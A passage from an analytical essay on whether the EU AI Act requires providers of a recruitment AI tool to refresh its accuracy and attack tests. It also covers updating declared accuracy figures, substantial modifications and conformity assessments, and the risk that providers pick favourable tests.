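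The 5-point drop may have several causes. Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into the effects of overuse, a different distribution and chance. They could not fully separate the first two because they knew of no original CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images that someone had kept hidden for years. The recruitment company can avoid this problem if, in 2027, it seals another 2,000 marked applications from the same random draw until 2029. If the old version then scores 91% on them, overuse and leakage explain about 1 of the 5 points. The other 4 come from the newer applications or from changes in how recruiters marked them. With samples of this size, each estimate could be off by almost 2 points.

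### Whether the Act requires a refresh

The best textual argument for a duty to refresh starts from Article 15(1), which requires systems to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues note that the Act does not define "lifecycle" and uses "lifetime" elsewhere. But both words include the years in which employers use the tool, and a test from 2027 is weak evidence about performance in 2029.

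Article 9 supports this argument because it makes risk management a continuous process with regular review and updating. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must regularly redetermine the appropriate level of robustness, given the system's purpose and the state of the art. Article 72, as worded on euaiact.com's *Article 72* page, also requires monitoring that lets the provider evaluate "continuous compliance". A provider would struggle to do this if its only accuracy figure were two years old.

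On the opposite reading, providers must test only before marketing and again after a substantial modification. Article 9 requires testing during development, as appropriate, and in any event before the system goes on the market. The Act's definition of testing data, which CEN-CENELEC repeat in their draft cybersecurity standard, covers only evaluation before that point. Article 15 requires providers to "design and develop" systems for consistent performance, which they can do before the first sale. Article 15(2) only requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks. A special rule on substantial modification would also seem to have little purpose if providers already had to retest continually.

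That last point is weaker than it looks, because the rule on substantial modification requires a complete new conformity assessment, which involves much more than a new test. The rest of the contrary reading is correct but incomplete. No provision requires a provider to replace its benchmark, and marked samples from daily use could keep the accuracy evidence current without a new one.

The Act therefore most likely requires current evidence but leaves the method to the provider. For cybersecurity, this comes closer to a duty to refresh the tests. An audit of ordinary applications can measure accuracy in 2029, but only new attack tests can show whether the tool would resist an attack that nobody has yet tried or noticed. The draft standard, prEN 18282, also suggests repeated testing, since its contents list includes a clause called "Life cycle triggers" under testing. The title doesn't specify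 which events trigger a test, and the final standard may differ.

### When to change the declared accuracy

A new version needs its own accuracy figure, because the declaration must describe the system that employers receive. For an unchanged version, the company has to decide whether a new result differs enough from the old one to change the declaration. When accuracy is near 92%, chance alone often produces differences of up to about 1.7 points between two random samples of 2,000 applications. A new result of 87% would therefore be a reason to change the declaration, but 91% would not, although the company could add the 91% result with its date.

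If the company had found the 87% figure before the new version was ready, it should have corrected the instructions for use at once, in line with AESIA's advice. It should also apply the same rule to rises and falls, because a provider that publishes every rise but waits for more data after every fall will soon declare too high a figure.

The company could write that the new version, 4.0, agreed with recruiters on 90% of 2,000 applications from January to June 2029, with a 95% interval from 88.7% to 91.3%. It could add that version 3.2 scored 87% on the same applications and that the earlier 92% came from a different test. Employers would then see both the improvement and the accuracy they can expect.

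### When a change calls for a new conformity assessment

A lower test result does not by itself require a new conformity assessment, since the tool has not changed. It may still show that the tool no longer complies, in which case the provider must take corrective action. A new assessment is required after a substantial modification, meaning a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), quoted in full on myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* page, this applies even if only the current deployer keeps using the modified system.

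The line is hard to draw. The definition covers changes that affect compliance, while the European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers more broadly to changes that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. CERRE tests the rule on a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs:

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool to assess staff for promotion, with new kinds of data, and adds analysis of video recordings | Likely, if the initial assessment did not anticipate it |
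| The retailer uses the unchanged tool for all its vacancies | Unclear, because it now affects more people |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear, because accuracy may shift between groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through the vendor's settings | Unclear, because the risks may change although the code has not |
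| The vendor replaces the underlying language model, which significantly affects accuracy | Depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it or the exemption for learning systems applies |

The retailer could become the provider of the modified tool and take on all of a provider's duties. CERRE expected the Commission's AI Office to issue guidelines on these questions but found them still in preparation in June 2026.

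The exemption for pre-determined changes covers systems that continue to learn after sale. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation under point 2(f) of Annex IV. For example, the provider could record that the tool updates itself every month on newly marked applications and releases the updated version only if accuracy stays above 90%, recall above 85% and the attack test results within their limits.

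This exemption probably does not cover a tool that the company retrains by hand once a year, because Recital 128 describes learning systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The company could also argue that the retraining is not a substantial modification, since the general definition excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. CERRE also treats anticipated changes and the exemption for learning systems as separate possibilities. Annual retraining with the same method, the same kind of data and fixed limits would probably qualify as planned.

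An unspecified "newer language model" probably would not. The company cannot describe in 2027 how a model from 2029 will behave, and a replacement may be more accurate but easier to manipulate. It is safer to treat the replacement as a substantial modification unless a comparison of both versions, including new attack tests, supports another conclusion. The extra burden is moderate for the recruitment company because it carries out its own assessment, but the maker of a medical device might have to go back to an outside body.

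### Moving targets, costs and favourable tests

A company that met its own 90% minimum in 2027 could fail it in 2029 with an unchanged tool, because the applications that employers receive have changed. Providers may object that refreshed tests keep changing what compliance requires, but the minimum has stayed the same. The objection is fairer when the new test is harder only because of how the company built it, for instance because its recruiters marked more carelessly. To help detect this, the company could run the old version of the tool on sealed applications from 2027 that the new recruiters have marked again.

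Cost is a more serious difficulty for small providers. The number of applications a test needs depends on the precision required and hardly at all on the number of customers, so a provider with six customers pays about as much as one with 60. The smaller provider could use only the 405 marked applications needed to detect a fall from 92% to 88%, but it would then learn little about small groups. It can also save money by comparing only the current version and its replacement, and by sharing new attacks with other providers.

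The hardest objection to answer is that a provider allowed to choose a new test may choose a favourable one. If a tool's true accuracy is 90%, picking the best of five random samples of 2,000 applications would raise its score by only about 0.8 points on average. Choosing which applications to count can raise the score much more. If the tool is right for 95% of office applications and 80% of warehouse applications, cutting the warehouse share of the test from a half to a sixth would raise the score by 5 points.

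The usual reply is that the provider can fix the rules of the refresh in advance. It could write down the date of the next draw, which employers to include, the sample size, the grounds for exclusion and the marking instructions, and deposit this plan with someone outside the development team. Zhang and colleagues made a similar commitment for GSM1k. They promised to publish the problems once three open models with different origins reached 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest, so that later results could not influence the decision to publish.

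This reply is mostly convincing for accuracy tests. A random draw under fixed rules leaves the company little room to pick favourable cases, and an authority can check afterwards whether the company followed its plan. But the rules themselves may be biased, for example if they leave out the employers with the most difficult vacancies. The company also can't anticipate new occupations or laws when it writes the rules. When it has to depart from its plan, it should record the reason before anyone sees the new scores, and report the result with and without the departure where it can.

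Fixed rules work less well for attack tests. A provider can commit to a date, a budget and a level of attacker knowledge, but it cannot write next year's attacks today, and it can still hire weak testers if it wants a good result. It could reduce that risk by requiring testers to show first that they can break an older version with known weaknesses. If they can't, their failure to break the new version is very little evidence that it is robust.
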